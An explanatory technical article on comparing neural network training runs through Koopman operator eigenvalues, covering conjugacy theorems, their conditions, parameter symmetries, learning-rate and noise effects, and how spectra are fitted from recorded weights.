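# Comparing neural network training runs with Koopman operators

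## Training as a dynamical system, and the tools for describing it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. An algorithm measures the network's error on example data, shifts every parameter slightly in a direction that should lower the error, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. A run's training trajectory is the record of these changing values, or of quantities that depend on them. Using Koopman operator theory, a branch of the mathematics of systems that change over time, researchers can summarise each trajectory in a short list of numbers and compare two runs by comparing their lists.

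Researchers may want to know whether two trained networks learned in the same way. The networks may differ in width, in optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights), or only in their random initial weights. For example, an engineer who gets a better result by widening a network may want to know whether the wider network learned differently or simply had more capacity. When AIMdyn (2023), the research company behind much of this work, announced its first attempt at an answer, it said that no general method existed for telling when such choices lead to equivalent training.

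### The update as a map

Write θ(t) for the full list of parameters after t updates. Training is then the repeated use of one rule:

θ(t+1) = T(θ(t))

The map T includes everything that determines the next step. Dogra and Redman (2020) list these factors in *Optimizing Neural Networks via Koopman Operator Theory* as the optimisation algorithm, the training data and the architecture. Any system of this form is a discrete-time dynamical system, where time is the number of updates.

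The formula is slightly idealised, because it assumes that T stays the same throughout and that θ contains all the information needed to apply T. Ordinary training does not quite meet either assumption. The learning rate, which scales the size of each shift, often shrinks on a schedule, most runs draw a fresh random batch of data at every step, and many optimisers keep a memory of earlier steps. That memory can easily be added to the state. Randomness can be handled with a version of the theory in which the operator returns the expected value of a later measurement, as *Koopman operator theory* (Mezić, Cortés and colleagues, 2026) sets out. Dogra and Redman avoided the randomness in one of their networks by using the same batch at every step.

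Every training run produces a loss curve, which tracks the number that training is meant to lower. The curve alone is a limited basis for comparing runs because it mixes several things together. Two networks that follow exactly the same T from different starting points produce different curves. A wide network may reach a lower loss than a narrow one because it can represent more functions, even if both descend in the same way. Similar curves are also weak evidence of similar training, since many different movements of the parameters produce the same loss.

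Grokking is an extreme example of the limits of loss and accuracy curves. A network fits its training data early, performs badly on unseen examples of the same task for a long time, and then rather suddenly does well on them. Power and colleagues first documented this in 2022 on modular arithmetic (addition in which the numbers wrap round, as on a clock), according to *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026). Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) point out in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* that loss and accuracy give no direct indication during the delay of when the change will come. This definition of grokking assumes a single task with some examples held back from training. Language-model pre-training has no such arrangement, so *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) looks for a similar delay using a proxy split of the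 data based on exposure during training.

Comparing the weights directly also fails, because the hidden units of a layer have no natural order. Swapping two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the network's list of parameters but not the function it computes. A layer of 40 units has about 8 × 10⁴⁷ possible orderings. Two runs could therefore compute the same function at every step and still have weight lists that are far apart. If the networks have different widths, their lists also have different lengths, so one cannot subtract one from the other.

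### The Koopman operator

An observable is any function g of the system's state: one weight, the loss, the probability that the network assigns to a correct answer. Koopman's idea was to stop following the state and follow the observables. The Koopman operator U takes an observable and returns another one, whose value now is the value the first will have one step later:

(Ug)(θ) = g(T(θ))

This operator is linear even when T is nonlinear. Adding two observables g and h and then advancing the sum one step gives the same result as advancing each one step and then adding them, so U(g + h) = Ug + Uh. The same holds for multiplying by a constant. *Dynamical Systems and Neural Networks* (Dogra, 2020) illustrates this with a loss that is a sum of parts, where the operator advances each part separately and the results sum to the advanced loss. But U acts on functions, and the space of functions has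 infinitely many dimensions, so a nonlinear problem in many variables becomes a linear problem in infinitely many.

What makes the trade worthwhile is that some observables behave very simply. An eigenfunction φ is a nonzero observable that one step of the dynamics merely multiplies by a constant λ, its Koopman eigenvalue:

φ(T(θ)) = λ φ(θ)

The rule "square the number" is a small nonlinear example. Starting from 3, it gives 9, 81, 6561. The logarithm of the number doubles at every step, so it evolves linearly and is an eigenfunction of the rule's Koopman operator, with eigenvalue 2.

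If the eigenfunctions are rich enough to build up an observable g, then the whole future of g follows from them:

g(θ(t)) = λ₁ᵗ φ₁(θ(0)) v₁ + λ₂ᵗ φ₂(θ(0)) v₂ + …

Each term evolves independently, in proportion to its own eigenvalue raised to the power t. The factor φ₁(θ(0)) is the amount of the first component in this run's starting point. The coefficient v₁, the Koopman mode, measures how strongly that component appears in the recorded quantities. Mezić and colleagues stress that eigenvalues and eigenfunctions are properties of the operator, while modes depend on the observable.

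That split is why eigenvalues appeal to anyone comparing runs. Initialisation enters through the φ factors and the choice of what to record enters through the modes, so in principle neither changes the eigenvalues. In practice, a fit cannot recover the eigenvalue of a component that is absent from the starting point or invisible in the chosen observables, because that component does not appear in the data.

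If eigenfunctions φ₁ and φ₂ have eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂, their product is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ₁λ₂. So the list of eigenvalues is usually infinite but redundant, and near a stable resting point the rest are products of a small set of principal eigenvalues. The sum is incomplete for chaotic systems, whose continuous spectrum adds an integral that no list of eigenvalues captures. Redman, Fonoberova and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic (Semi-)Conjugacy via Koopman Operator Theory*, assumed there was no continuous spectrum because the convergent algorithms they studied should not behave chaotically. That is reasonable for a method that settles down to an answer, but the absence of chaos is a further assumption when training a large network.

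### Gradient descent on a quadratic loss

The simplest training problem has one parameter θ and the loss ½aθ², a parabola whose minimum lies at zero and whose steepness a sets. Gradient descent subtracts the slope, aθ, times the learning rate η:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − ηaθ(t) = (1 − ηa) θ(t)

In *On the Koopman operator of algorithms*, Dietrich, Thiem and Kevrekidis (2019) worked out the Koopman operator of this update, which they treated as a standard method for solving a differential equation. The parameter θ is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1 − ηa, and each higher power θⁿ (n = 2, 3, …) is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue (1 − ηa)ⁿ.

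With a = 1 and η = 0.1, the eigenvalue is 0.9, so the parameter loses a tenth of its value at each step. The loss is proportional to θ², so its eigenvalue is 0.81. Runs starting from θ = 10 and θ = 1 have the same eigenvalues, although the first has a loss one hundred times larger at every step and could seem to be going badly if we saw only the loss curves. A run on a parabola twice as steep with half the learning rate also has the eigenvalue 0.9. Halving the learning rate alone raises the eigenvalue to 0.95, because the eigenvalue measures change per update and the parameter now needs about twice as many steps to shrink by the same factor.

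Raising the learning rate η in the example changes the eigenvalue and therefore how the parameter moves. At η = 1 the eigenvalue is 0 and the parameter reaches the minimum in one step. At 1.5 it is −0.5, and the parameter jumps back and forth across the minimum by shrinking amounts. At 2 it is −1 and the jumps stay the same size. At 2.5 it is −1.5, so the jumps grow and training diverges. Stability depends only on the eigenvalue's absolute value.

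Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers, so papers in this field plot them on a plane with the unit circle, which is the set of all numbers of size 1. A component decays if its eigenvalue lies inside the circle, and it decays more slowly the nearer the eigenvalue is to the circle. An eigenvalue of 0.9 halves the component in about 7 steps, while 0.99 takes about 69. An eigenvalue outside the circle means growth, and even at 1.01 a component doubles about every 70 steps. If some weights increase over the first hundred updates and then level off, a fit to those updates may well produce an eigenvalue above 1, but it describes only that stretch of training.

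A component whose eigenvalue lies on the unit circle neither grows nor decays. If the eigenvalue is exactly 1, the component stays constant along a run. Dietrich and colleagues ran gradient descent on Himmelblau's function, a two-parameter test surface with four minima, and estimated the eigenfunctions whose eigenvalues were close to 1. Grouping starting points by the values of these eigenfunctions separated the four regions where descent leads to different minima.

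When the recorded quantities are real numbers, complex eigenvalues come in pairs, r(cos ω ± i sin ω). Each pair produces an oscillation that advances by the angle ω and changes in amplitude by the factor r at each step. *Koopman Operator, Geometry, and Learning* (Mezić, 2020) uses the example of pure rotation, whose eigenvalues lie on the unit circle. In training, momentum is a common source of such pairs. Suppose the gradient descent above, with a = 1 and η = 0.1, also adds 90% of its previous step to each new one. The state now consists of the present and previous values of θ, and the eigenvalues are 0.9 ± 0.3i. Their size is about 0.95 and their angle about 18 degrees, so the parameter swings through the minimum and back every 19 or 20 steps, and the swings shrink by about 5% per step.

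### Conjugacy, informally

One possible meaning of "learned in the same way" is that the two systems are conjugate, which means that some invertible change of coordinates turns the trajectories of one into the trajectories of the other, step for step. If T is the first system's update rule, S is the second's and h is the change of coordinates, the condition is h(T(θ)) = S(h(θ)). Updating and then changing coordinates gives the same result as changing coordinates and then updating. Reordering hidden units is one such change of coordinates. If someone shuffles a network's hidden units before training with ordinary gradient descent, and feeds both versions the same data, the shuffled network's trajectory is the shuffled copy of the original one.

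Some equivalences between systems are less obvious. Newton's method for solving z² + 1 = 0 replaces z by (z² − 1)/2z, and Dietrich and colleagues use a known change of coordinates that turns this into squaring. Started from 0.5i, the method moves to 1.25i, then 1.025i, then 1.0003i, approaching the solution i. In the new coordinates, the sizes of these four points are 3, 9, 81 and 6561. The logarithm of that size is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 2, which is outside the unit circle even though the method converges extremely fast. This observable grows because it becomes infinite at the solution, and it roughly tracks the number of correct digits, which doubles at each step. An eigenvalue above 1 means that some observable grows, which is a problem only for some observables.

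The example in Redman and colleagues' 2022 paper most relevant to comparing training involves two optimisers, tested on a problem with one variable and a known answer. One adds a correction to its variable at each step, as gradient descent does, while the other multiplies its variable by a factor. The exponential function converts the first algorithm's output into the second's. Conjugate systems that settle to a resting point share their principal eigenvalues if the change of coordinates is smooth in both directions, and the estimated spectra of the two algorithms nearly coincided. The smallest eigenvalues differed the most, which Redman and colleagues attribute to a simple numerical scheme and few data points. They acknowledge that deciding what counts as a match requires some judgment.

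### From mechanics to neural networks

Bernard Koopman introduced the operator in 1931 for Hamiltonian systems, which are idealised mechanical systems that lose no energy, and extended the work with John von Neumann a year later. By Igor Mezić's count, the 1931 paper had only about 100 citations by 1990. In Koopman's setting nothing decays, so every eigenvalue lies on the unit circle. This makes the original theory a poor fit for training, where the main interest is in what decays and how fast. *Modern Koopman Theory for Dynamical Systems (2021)* credits Mezić and colleagues with extending the theory to systems that dissipate energy. Mezić introduced the decomposition into modes in 2005. Later work connected it to dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), a least-squares method from fluid mechanics that estimates the operator from recorded data, which made it possible to apply the theory without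 knowing a system's equations.

In 2019, Dietrich and colleagues proposed that Koopman spectra might be used to measure distances between algorithms, and suggested applying the operator to neural network training. In April 2020, Dogra described training in these terms, with either the loss or the weights as observables, but did not fit any operators. That June, Dogra and Redman estimated operators from a stretch of training and used them to predict the weights that followed, aiming to speed up training. Over the window they tested, prediction was more than ten times faster than continuing to train. In the ten best-predicted networks of one experiment, the typical error was under half a percent of the distance the weights had actually moved. This was not a hard test, because the weights were by then moving in nearly straight lines, but predictions were also usable for a second network with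 curved trajectories.

A February 2023 preprint introduced the use of spectra to decide whether networks train equivalently. According to AIMdyn's announcement, it first compared two optimisers already known to be equivalent, online mirror descent and online gradient descent, and found highly overlapping spectra. It then studied fully connected networks, where the ratio of learning rate to batch size, the layer width, the kind of data and the activation function all affected the result. *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics*, by Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues, extended the work to convolutional networks and transformers and was a spotlight paper at NeurIPS in December 2024.

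The field's description of the method has since become rather confident. In their 2026 tutorial, Mezić and colleagues write that two networks are dynamically equivalent if their Koopman spectra "are conjugate", and that data alone can settle this. Mezić also co-wrote the 2024 paper, so this is not an independent endorsement. The wording is also loose, because conjugacy is a relation between systems rather than spectra. Matching eigenvalues are evidence of conjugacy, but the strength of that evidence depends on conditions that the tutorial's summary does not mention.

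## What equal Koopman eigenvalues show about two training runs

The 2024 comparisons of training runs by Redman and colleagues rest on a theorem about conjugacy. For two update rules T₁ and T₂ and an invertible change of coordinates h, the condition for conjugacy is

h(T₁(x)) = T₂(h(x))

for every state x. The theorem that connects this equation to eigenvalues applies to systems that settle down. A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged, such as a minimum of the loss under gradient descent. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the updates lead to it. Redman and colleagues state that two maps, each in the basin of a stable fixed point, are topologically conjugate if and only if their Koopman eigenvalues are the same. They credit the theorem to Mezić's *Spectrum of the Koopman Operator, Spectral Expansions in Functional Spaces* (2017), which appeared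 in a journal in 2020.

This brief statement of the theorem omits conditions that both directions of the "if and only if" need, and training often violates them. Mezić notes in his introduction that equal spectra do not imply conjugacy in general. John von Neumann and Andrey Kolmogorov showed this with examples whose spectra are wholly or partly continuous.

### The argument and its conditions

Getting from conjugacy to equal eigenvalues takes one line, which Redman and colleagues gave as their proof in 2022. If φ is an eigenfunction of T₂ with eigenvalue λ, then

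φ(h(T₁(x))) = φ(T₂(h(x))) = λ φ(h(x))

so applying h and then φ gives an eigenfunction of T₁ with the same λ. Since h is invertible, the calculation also works in the other direction, and the two lists coincide.

The converse is harder to prove, and the 2022 paper only cites it. One can prove it through linear systems, using results in Mezić's paper. Near a fixed point, a smooth update rule behaves almost like multiplication by a matrix, called its linearisation. Mezić gives conditions under which a change of coordinates makes this exact over the whole basin. Near the fixed point, he uses a classical theorem by Hartman. For a state further away, he runs the system forward until it comes close, changes coordinates there, and runs the linear system backwards for the same length of time.

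Applying this to both training rules gives two matrices, A and B. They are conjugate if an invertible matrix H satisfies HA = BH. When such an H exists, composing the coordinate changes from T₁ to A, from A to B and from B to T₂ gives h.

Mezić proves the linearisation theorem for continuous time and remarks that the paper's results largely carry over to step-by-step maps, with modifications. One modification matters for optimisers because an update, unlike a continuous flow, can send different states to the same place, and then it can't be reversed. For example, squaring and cubing a number both have a fixed point at 0 with linearisation 0, but only cubing is invertible, so no h connects them.

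For training rules, then, the conditions are these:

- Each rule has a fixed point whose linearisation has all its eigenvalues strictly inside the unit circle and none equal to zero, and each run starts in that point's basin.
- Both rules are invertible on their basins and twice continuously differentiable. Networks built from ReLU units, whose response has a kink at zero, do not satisfy this everywhere.
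- The two states have the same number of dimensions.
- The matching eigenvalues are the complete set of principal eigenvalues, counted with repetitions, and the matrix H exists.

The last condition refers to principal eigenvalues because two systems can have the same full set of eigenvalues without being smoothly conjugate. For example, a two-parameter system with principal eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.81 is not smoothly conjugate to one with 0.9 and 0.729. But products of eigenvalues are also eigenvalues, so the full set for both systems is every power of 0.9.

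The recorded quantities must also be complete enough to distinguish the runs. On the loss ½θ², gradient descent has the eigenvalue 0.9 with a learning rate of 0.1 and −0.9 with a learning rate of 1.9. The first run approaches the minimum from one side, while the second jumps across it at every step. In both runs the loss is multiplied by 0.81 at each step, so their eigenvalues match if only the loss is recorded.

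### Smooth and topological conjugacy

Redman and colleagues describe conjugacy in words as a smooth invertible mapping, but their formal definition requires only a homeomorphism, a continuous map with a continuous inverse. The theorem depends on which definition is used.

The rules x → x/2 and x → x/4 are topologically conjugate, but their linear eigenvalues are different, ½ and ¼. The conjugacy is h(x) = sign(x)x², which squares a number and keeps its sign. Halving x and then applying h gives sign(x)x²/4, the same result as applying h and then dividing by 4. Both h and its inverse are continuous, as topological conjugacy requires.

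This h is not smooth in both directions, because its inverse is a signed square root, which has infinite slope at zero. No other h satisfying h(x/2) = h(x)/4 avoids this problem. If h is differentiable at zero, differentiating both sides there gives h′(0)/2 = h′(0)/4, so h′(0) must be 0 and the inverse cannot have a finite slope there. In more dimensions, the same calculation shows that if h and its inverse are both differentiable, the two linearisations are similar matrices and therefore have equal eigenvalues. Smoothness in one direction does not guarantee equal eigenvalues. Cubing, for example, is a "smooth invertible mapping", as the definition in the 2022 paper by Redman and colleagues requires, but it turns multiplication by 0.9 into multiplication by 0.729.

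However, *Applied Koopmanism* (2012), by Budišić, Mohr and Mezić, includes a proposition on the spectral equivalence of topologically conjugate systems. The two facts are compatible because a spectrum depends on which functions count as observables. If every continuous function counts, then |x|ᵖ is an eigenfunction of x → x/2 for any positive p, with eigenvalue 2⁻ᵖ, so every number between 0 and 1 is an eigenvalue. The same is true of x → x/4, so the spectra agree, but they no longer show how fast either system decays.

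If we count only smooth eigenfunctions, x → x/2 has the eigenvalues 1, ½, ¼, ⅛, …, while x → x/4 has 1, ¼, 1/16, …. The lists then identify the systems, but only smooth conjugacy preserves them. *Existence and uniqueness of global Koopman eigenfunctions* makes this choice of functions precise by completely classifying the infinitely differentiable eigenfunctions of an infinitely differentiable system, provided that the linearisation is diagonalisable and none of its eigenvalues is a product of others.

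Topological conjugacy is a very weak relation between systems that converge. Gradient descent with the eigenvalue 0.9 is topologically conjugate to gradient descent with the eigenvalue 0.5, through a function that raises the magnitude of x to a power of about 6.6 and keeps its sign. In any number of dimensions, two invertible linear maps that shrink everything to zero are topologically conjugate if their determinants have the same sign. So when Redman and colleagues report that two networks have non-conjugate training dynamics, different eigenvalues can establish at most that no smooth conjugacy exists. That is arguably the more useful finding, since a relation that almost any two convergent runs satisfy would not help an engineer much.

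### Repeated eigenvalues

Redman and colleagues motivate their method with linear systems, and write that matrices A and B are conjugate if and only if they have the same eigenvalues. This is true for diagonalisable matrices, which have a full set of eigenvectors, but it can fail for others, for example with momentum.

Plain gradient descent on ½(θ₁² + θ₂²), with a learning rate of 0.1, multiplies both parameters by 0.9 at each step. Its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.9. Now train a single parameter on ½θ² with a learning rate of 0.01, and add 81% of the previous step to each new one. The state again has two numbers, the present and previous values of θ, and the eigenvalues are again 0.9 and 0.9. But this matrix has only one eigenvector. Starting at rest from θ = 1, the parameter follows

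θ(t) = (1 + 0.1t) × 0.9ᵗ

With momentum, about 70% of the starting value remains after 10 updates, compared with 35% under plain gradient descent. After 50 updates, the run with momentum is six times as far from the minimum as the run without it. No change of coordinates that is smooth in both directions can remove the growing factor.

Mezić covers such cases with generalised eigenfunctions, which evolve as powers of t multiplied by exponentials. He proves that a sufficiently smooth conjugacy carries these over too, but comparing eigenvalues alone ignores them. Eigenvalues fitted to data are unlikely to repeat exactly, but two nearly equal eigenvalues can produce almost the same behaviour as a repeated one over a short recording.

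### Semi-conjugacy

Suppose h satisfies the same equation but is not invertible, so that several states of T₁ correspond to one state of T₂. The one-line calculation still shows that every eigenvalue of T₂ is an eigenvalue of T₁, but T₁ may have others. Redman and colleagues therefore treat one spectrum containing another as the sign of a semi-conjugacy. They also require h to reach every state of T₂. Without that requirement, a map sending every state to the fixed point of T₂ would satisfy the equation, and every system would be semi-conjugate to every other.

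A 2022 paper by Redman and colleagues gives an example that can be solved by hand. One algorithm has two variables, x₁ and x₂, and the other has a single variable, ξ. The combination −x₁ + 2x₂ follows exactly the same update rule as ξ. When the function to minimise is x², the one-variable algorithm has the eigenvalue 0.6, and the two-variable algorithm has the eigenvalues 0.6 and 2. The two-variable algorithm therefore diverges, with one component doubling at every step, even though it contains a complete copy of the one-variable algorithm, which converges. The fitted spectra had the same pattern, with the growing component only in the two-variable system.

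The 2022 paper makes the slightly stronger claim that the principal eigenvalues of the small system are among the principal eigenvalues of the large one, but its proof does not establish this. For example, if the large system multiplies θ₁ by 0.9 and θ₂ by 0.5, and h(θ₁, θ₂) = θ₁³, then the small system has the principal eigenvalue 0.729, which appears in the large system only as 0.9³. An observer therefore also has to search products of the large system's principal eigenvalues, and a long list of products is likely to contain something close to almost any small eigenvalue.

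Semi-conjugacy also matters for networks of different sizes. No continuous invertible map exists between spaces of different dimensions, so a network with 10 hidden units and one with 40 cannot have conjugate dynamics in their full sets of weights. If their spectra match, any conjugacy can hold only between lower-dimensional parts of the two training processes.

### Symmetries of the parameters

Redman and colleagues name three ways of changing a network's weight list without changing its function:

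- Reordering the hidden units of a layer.
- Rescaling consecutive linear layers, by multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant.
- Rotating the query and key projections of a transformer. These are the two matrices, Q and K, whose outputs the attention mechanism compares through a dot product. Applying one rotation R to both leaves every dot product unchanged.

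Each of these is an invertible linear change of coordinates P. Replacing every snapshot θ(t) of a run with Pθ(t) gives a sequence that follows the rule PTP⁻¹, which is conjugate to T with P as h. Redman and colleagues write out the argument for reordering, which changes the arguments of the eigenfunctions but not the eigenvalues. The same reasoning applies to rescaling and rotation.

Applying P to the initial weights and training again is different. The new run is the transformed copy of the old one only if the update rule commutes with P, so that T(Pθ) = PT(θ). Gradient descent moves in the steepest downhill direction, which depends on how we measure distance between weight lists. It commutes with reordering and rotation because they preserve distances, which rescaling does not.

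The smallest example is a network with two linear layers of one weight each, w₁ and w₂, and the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Every pair with w₁w₂ = 1 is a minimum and gives the same network function. Near a minimum, gradient descent has the eigenvalue 1 along the valley of minima and 1 − η(w₁² + w₂²) across it. With a learning rate η of 0.1, the eigenvalue across the valley is 0.8 at the minimum (1, 1) and 0.575 at (2, 0.5). At (5, 0.2) it is about −1.5, so gradient descent cannot settle there.

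The choice of optimiser can break the rotation symmetry too. Adam, a common optimiser for transformers, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of that weight's typical gradient size. It commutes with reordering the units, because each estimate moves with its weight, but not with a general rotation, which mixes the weights. Comparing two separately trained transformers by their eigenvalues therefore removes differences in the order of the units, but not every difference between equivalent starting points.

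### Learning rates and the unit of time

Conjugacy matches trajectories step for step, so changing the learning rate counts as changing the dynamics. On the loss ½θ², a rate of 0.1 gives the eigenvalue 0.9 and a rate of 0.2 gives 0.8. Starting from θ = 1, the run with the smaller rate reaches 0.81, 0.656 and 0.531 after two, four and six updates. The run with the larger rate reaches 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512 after one, two and three. The two runs follow nearly the same path, but they are not equivalent by the eigenvalue test.

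Rescaling time removes most of the discrepancy. Two small steps have the eigenvalue 0.9² = 0.81, which is close to 0.8. For arbitrary learning rates, we can divide the logarithm of each eigenvalue by the corresponding rate, which here gives −1.05 and −1.12. Both are near −1, the rate of decay in the limit of very small steps.

The correction works less well in steep directions. If the loss is three times as steep, two small steps have the eigenvalue 0.49 and one large step has 0.4. If it is six times as steep, the values are 0.16 and −0.2, so only the run with the larger learning rate overshoots the minimum. Rescaling time cannot turn one of these values into the other. A mismatch between runs with different learning rates can therefore mean that one is faster, that they move differently, or both, and the raw eigenvalues are not enough to distinguish these cases.

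### Where real training departs from the theorem

The theorem concerns one basin at a time. In 2022, Redman and colleagues tested two algorithms that are related by a linear change of coordinates. They fixed the starting point of one, varied the starting point of the other over a square, and measured the distance between their spectra. When both algorithms minimised x², which has a single minimum, the distance was below 10⁻¹⁵ for every starting point. When they minimised −cos(x), which has many minima, the distance rose for some starting points because the second algorithm had moved into a different regime. Redman and colleagues call such algorithms locally conjugate. Two runs with equivalent update rules may therefore have different spectra because they started at different points.

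In large networks, minima often form connected valleys, like the one in the two-weight example. Any symmetry that can be applied in small amounts, such as a slight rotation of the query and key projections, normally produces such a valley. The eigenvalue along a valley is exactly 1, which violates the requirement that all eigenvalues lie strictly inside the unit circle. Mezić uses a theorem by Palmer to treat directions along which the motion neither grows nor decays. But the change of coordinates is then only continuous, and the motion along those directions can remain nonlinear, so the eigenvalues no longer determine the system.

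The decay rate across a valley can also vary from place to place, as it does in the two-weight network. Mezić describes a similar problem with a pendulum, which swings more slowly when its swings are wider. Each recording of the pendulum has sharp frequencies, but they depend on the starting point. The Koopman operator of the whole system therefore has a continuous spectrum, even though the motion is not chaotic. Likewise, two runs with the same update rule can produce clean but different eigenvalues if they end at different places in a valley.

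**Early and unstable phases.** In principle, a run has its basin's eigenvalues from the first update. Mezić extends an eigenfunction from the neighbourhood of the fixed point to a distant state by following the state until it reaches that neighbourhood, taking the eigenfunction's value there, and scaling it back according to the time taken. A recording that stops early does not include the arrival this method needs. Away from fixed points, the theory does not restrict the eigenvalues. Mezić points out that one can construct local eigenfunctions with any eigenvalue around any state that is not at rest.

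Under steady drift, x → x + 1, the observable eᶜˣ is multiplied by eᶜ at each step. Since c can be any number, any nonzero number can be a Koopman eigenvalue. Near any state that is not at rest, a change of coordinates can turn a smooth flow into steady drift, so conjugacy hardly distinguishes one system from another over a short stretch. Fitted eigenvalues can still differ, but they describe how the chosen observables grew or shrank over the chosen window. This affects much of the 2024 work, including the eigenvalues outside the unit circle that Redman and colleagues found in the first 100 updates of transformers that later grok. Such differences may be real and useful, but they don't prove that two training runs are non-conjugate.

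**Learning-rate schedules.** For the loss ½θ², dropping the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 partway through a run changes the eigenvalue from 0.9 to 0.99, and a fit across the drop mixes the two. Adding the learning rate to the state would restore a fixed rule, but two runs' eigenvalues could then match just because the runs used the same schedule. If the rate shrinks by 1% at every update, the enlarged system comes to rest wherever the parameters end up as the rate approaches zero, and its eigenvalues there are 1 and 0.99, whatever the loss.

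**Minibatch noise.** Redman and colleagues acknowledge that the expansion into eigenfunctions does not hold for stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a random batch of examples. They give two reasons for using it anyway. One is the stochastic Koopman operator, the version of the theory that works with expected values:

(Ug)(θ) = E[g(T_b(θ))]

Here T_b is the update for batch b, and E is the average over all possible next batches. On this view, the eigenvalues describe the average dynamics of training. Their other, practical reason is that earlier researchers had already used Koopman models of noisy training to speed up training and to remove unneeded weights from networks.

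Averaging over noise discards some differences that matter. Suppose each update multiplies θ by 0.9 and then adds random noise with mean zero. The expected value of θ still shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step, and the stochastic operator has the same eigenvalues on polynomials in θ as without noise. But the noiseless run settles at the minimum and the noisy one never does, so the two can't be conjugate.

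Noise can also alter the relation between eigenvalues. If half the batches multiply θ by 1 and half by 0.8, the expected value of θ is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, but the expected value of θ² is multiplied by 0.82, not 0.9² = 0.81. The eigenvalue of a product of eigenfunctions is then no longer the product of their eigenvalues, so a few principal eigenvalues no longer determine the rest.

A Koopman model that predicts the next stretch of weights has captured something about training, but not necessarily the correct eigenvalues. Prediction requires only that the model's components add up to roughly the right trajectory, and quite different sets of eigenvalues can do that over a short window.

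Redman and colleagues agree that equal eigenvalues do not imply conjugacy for chaotic systems. They still hold their 2022 view that a useful algorithm probably avoids chaos, and they point to extensions of the theory that may cover continuous spectra.

Training can be chaotic even with a single parameter. Gradient descent on the loss x³/3 − x²/2, which has a minimum at x = 1, is the logistic map in different coordinates. From starting points between 0 and 1, it settles at the minimum for learning rates below 2. At a rate of 3 it is chaotic, and x wanders between 0 and 4/3 without converging. This example supports Redman and colleagues' view, since nobody would choose that learning rate. However, their own introduction cites research on how learning algorithms that do not converge generalise, so a useful algorithm need not settle at a fixed point.

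If the dynamics are chaotic, two systems can have the same Koopman eigenvalues, and even equivalent Koopman operators, without being conjugate. Two Bernoulli shifts provide an example. One reads off an endless sequence of fair coin tosses, one per step, and the other does the same with rolls of a die. The only eigenvalue of either system is 1, which belongs to the constant observables, and their full Koopman operators are the same up to a change of basis that preserves lengths and angles. The systems are not conjugate, because a die roll produces more information per step than a coin toss.

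*Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) works through a case of this kind and explains what comparing operators misses. A change of coordinates between states also converts observables, and converting the product of two observables gives the product of the converted ones. A change of basis that makes two operators look alike need not preserve products in this way. Godara and colleagues therefore consider only alignments that some invertible map between states could produce.

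## Recording the runs and fitting the operator

In small examples, researchers can calculate the eigenvalues directly from the update rule. They can't do this for a real network, so they estimate the eigenvalues from recorded runs. They choose observables, gather several nearby runs, pick a window of updates, reduce the number of recorded quantities, add delays, fit a matrix and check the fit. Each of these choices can change the estimated eigenvalues, even when the training is the same.

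A problem with two weights is small enough to follow through the whole procedure. The loss is ½(θ₁² + 4θ₂²), the learning rate is 0.1 and the run starts at (1, 1). Each update multiplies θ₁ by 0.9 and θ₂ by 0.6:

| Updates | θ₁ | θ₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.58725 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.216 | 0.35903 |

### Choosing the observables

A recording of the weights contains the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.6. The loss after t updates is ½ × 0.81ᵗ + 2 × 0.36ᵗ, so a recording of the loss contains only the squares of those eigenvalues, 0.81 and 0.36. All four numbers are Koopman eigenvalues of the same update rule. Comparing the weights of one run with the loss of another would therefore show a difference even if the runs were identical. Recording only the loss also discards information that no later processing can recover. For example, runs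 that start from (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same loss at every step.

The loss does have practical advantages, since it is a single number whatever the size of the network and does not change when the hidden units are reordered. For their 2024 experiments, Redman and colleagues recorded weights instead, but only those between the last hidden layer and the output. Their fully connected networks classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Such a network with 784 inputs, 40 hidden units and 10 outputs has 31,360 weights in its first layer and 400 in its second, so the recording covers about 1.3% of its weights.

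They chose the output layer because it takes less computation to analyse and because its weights determine how the earlier layers evolve, since the error signal passes backwards through them. The second reason is only partly right, because the first layer's error signal also depends on that layer's own weights, which in turn affect how the output weights change.

The network with two weights in a row and the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² is a simple case. Suppose the output weight w₂ is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. If w₁ is 1, the network is at a minimum and w₂ doesn't change. If w₁ is 2, the next update moves w₂ to 0.8. The same recorded value can be followed by two different values, so no rule that uses only the current w₂ can predict the next one correctly in both cases.

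The optimiser's memory is another hidden part of the state. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient, so the full state is about three times as long as the list of weights. Redman and colleagues trained their convolutional networks with Adam but recorded only the weights. Past weights can recover some of the hidden state. They recover all of the optimiser's memory for plain momentum, but with Adam one past step gives only a combination of the two averages.

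### Gathering nearby runs

A single run may never show some components. If the two-weight problem starts at (1, 0), θ₂ stays at zero and the recording contains only the eigenvalue 0.9. Repeated eigenvalues cause a similar problem. If the loss were equally steep in both directions, every run would move straight toward the minimum, and one recording could not show that 0.9 occurs twice.

Runs from different starting points can supply the missing directions, but independent random starts are risky in a large network. They may lead to different minima with different eigenvalues, and a single matrix fitted to all of them would mix the two sets. Redman and colleagues therefore took one random initialisation and made nine slightly altered copies, multiplying each weight by

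1 + 0.001ξ

where ξ is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The typical change is 0.1% of the weight. They trained all ten networks on the same batches in the same order, pooled the recordings and fitted one spectrum to the group. They then repeated the whole exercise with new random initialisations, and each group of ten produced its own spectrum.

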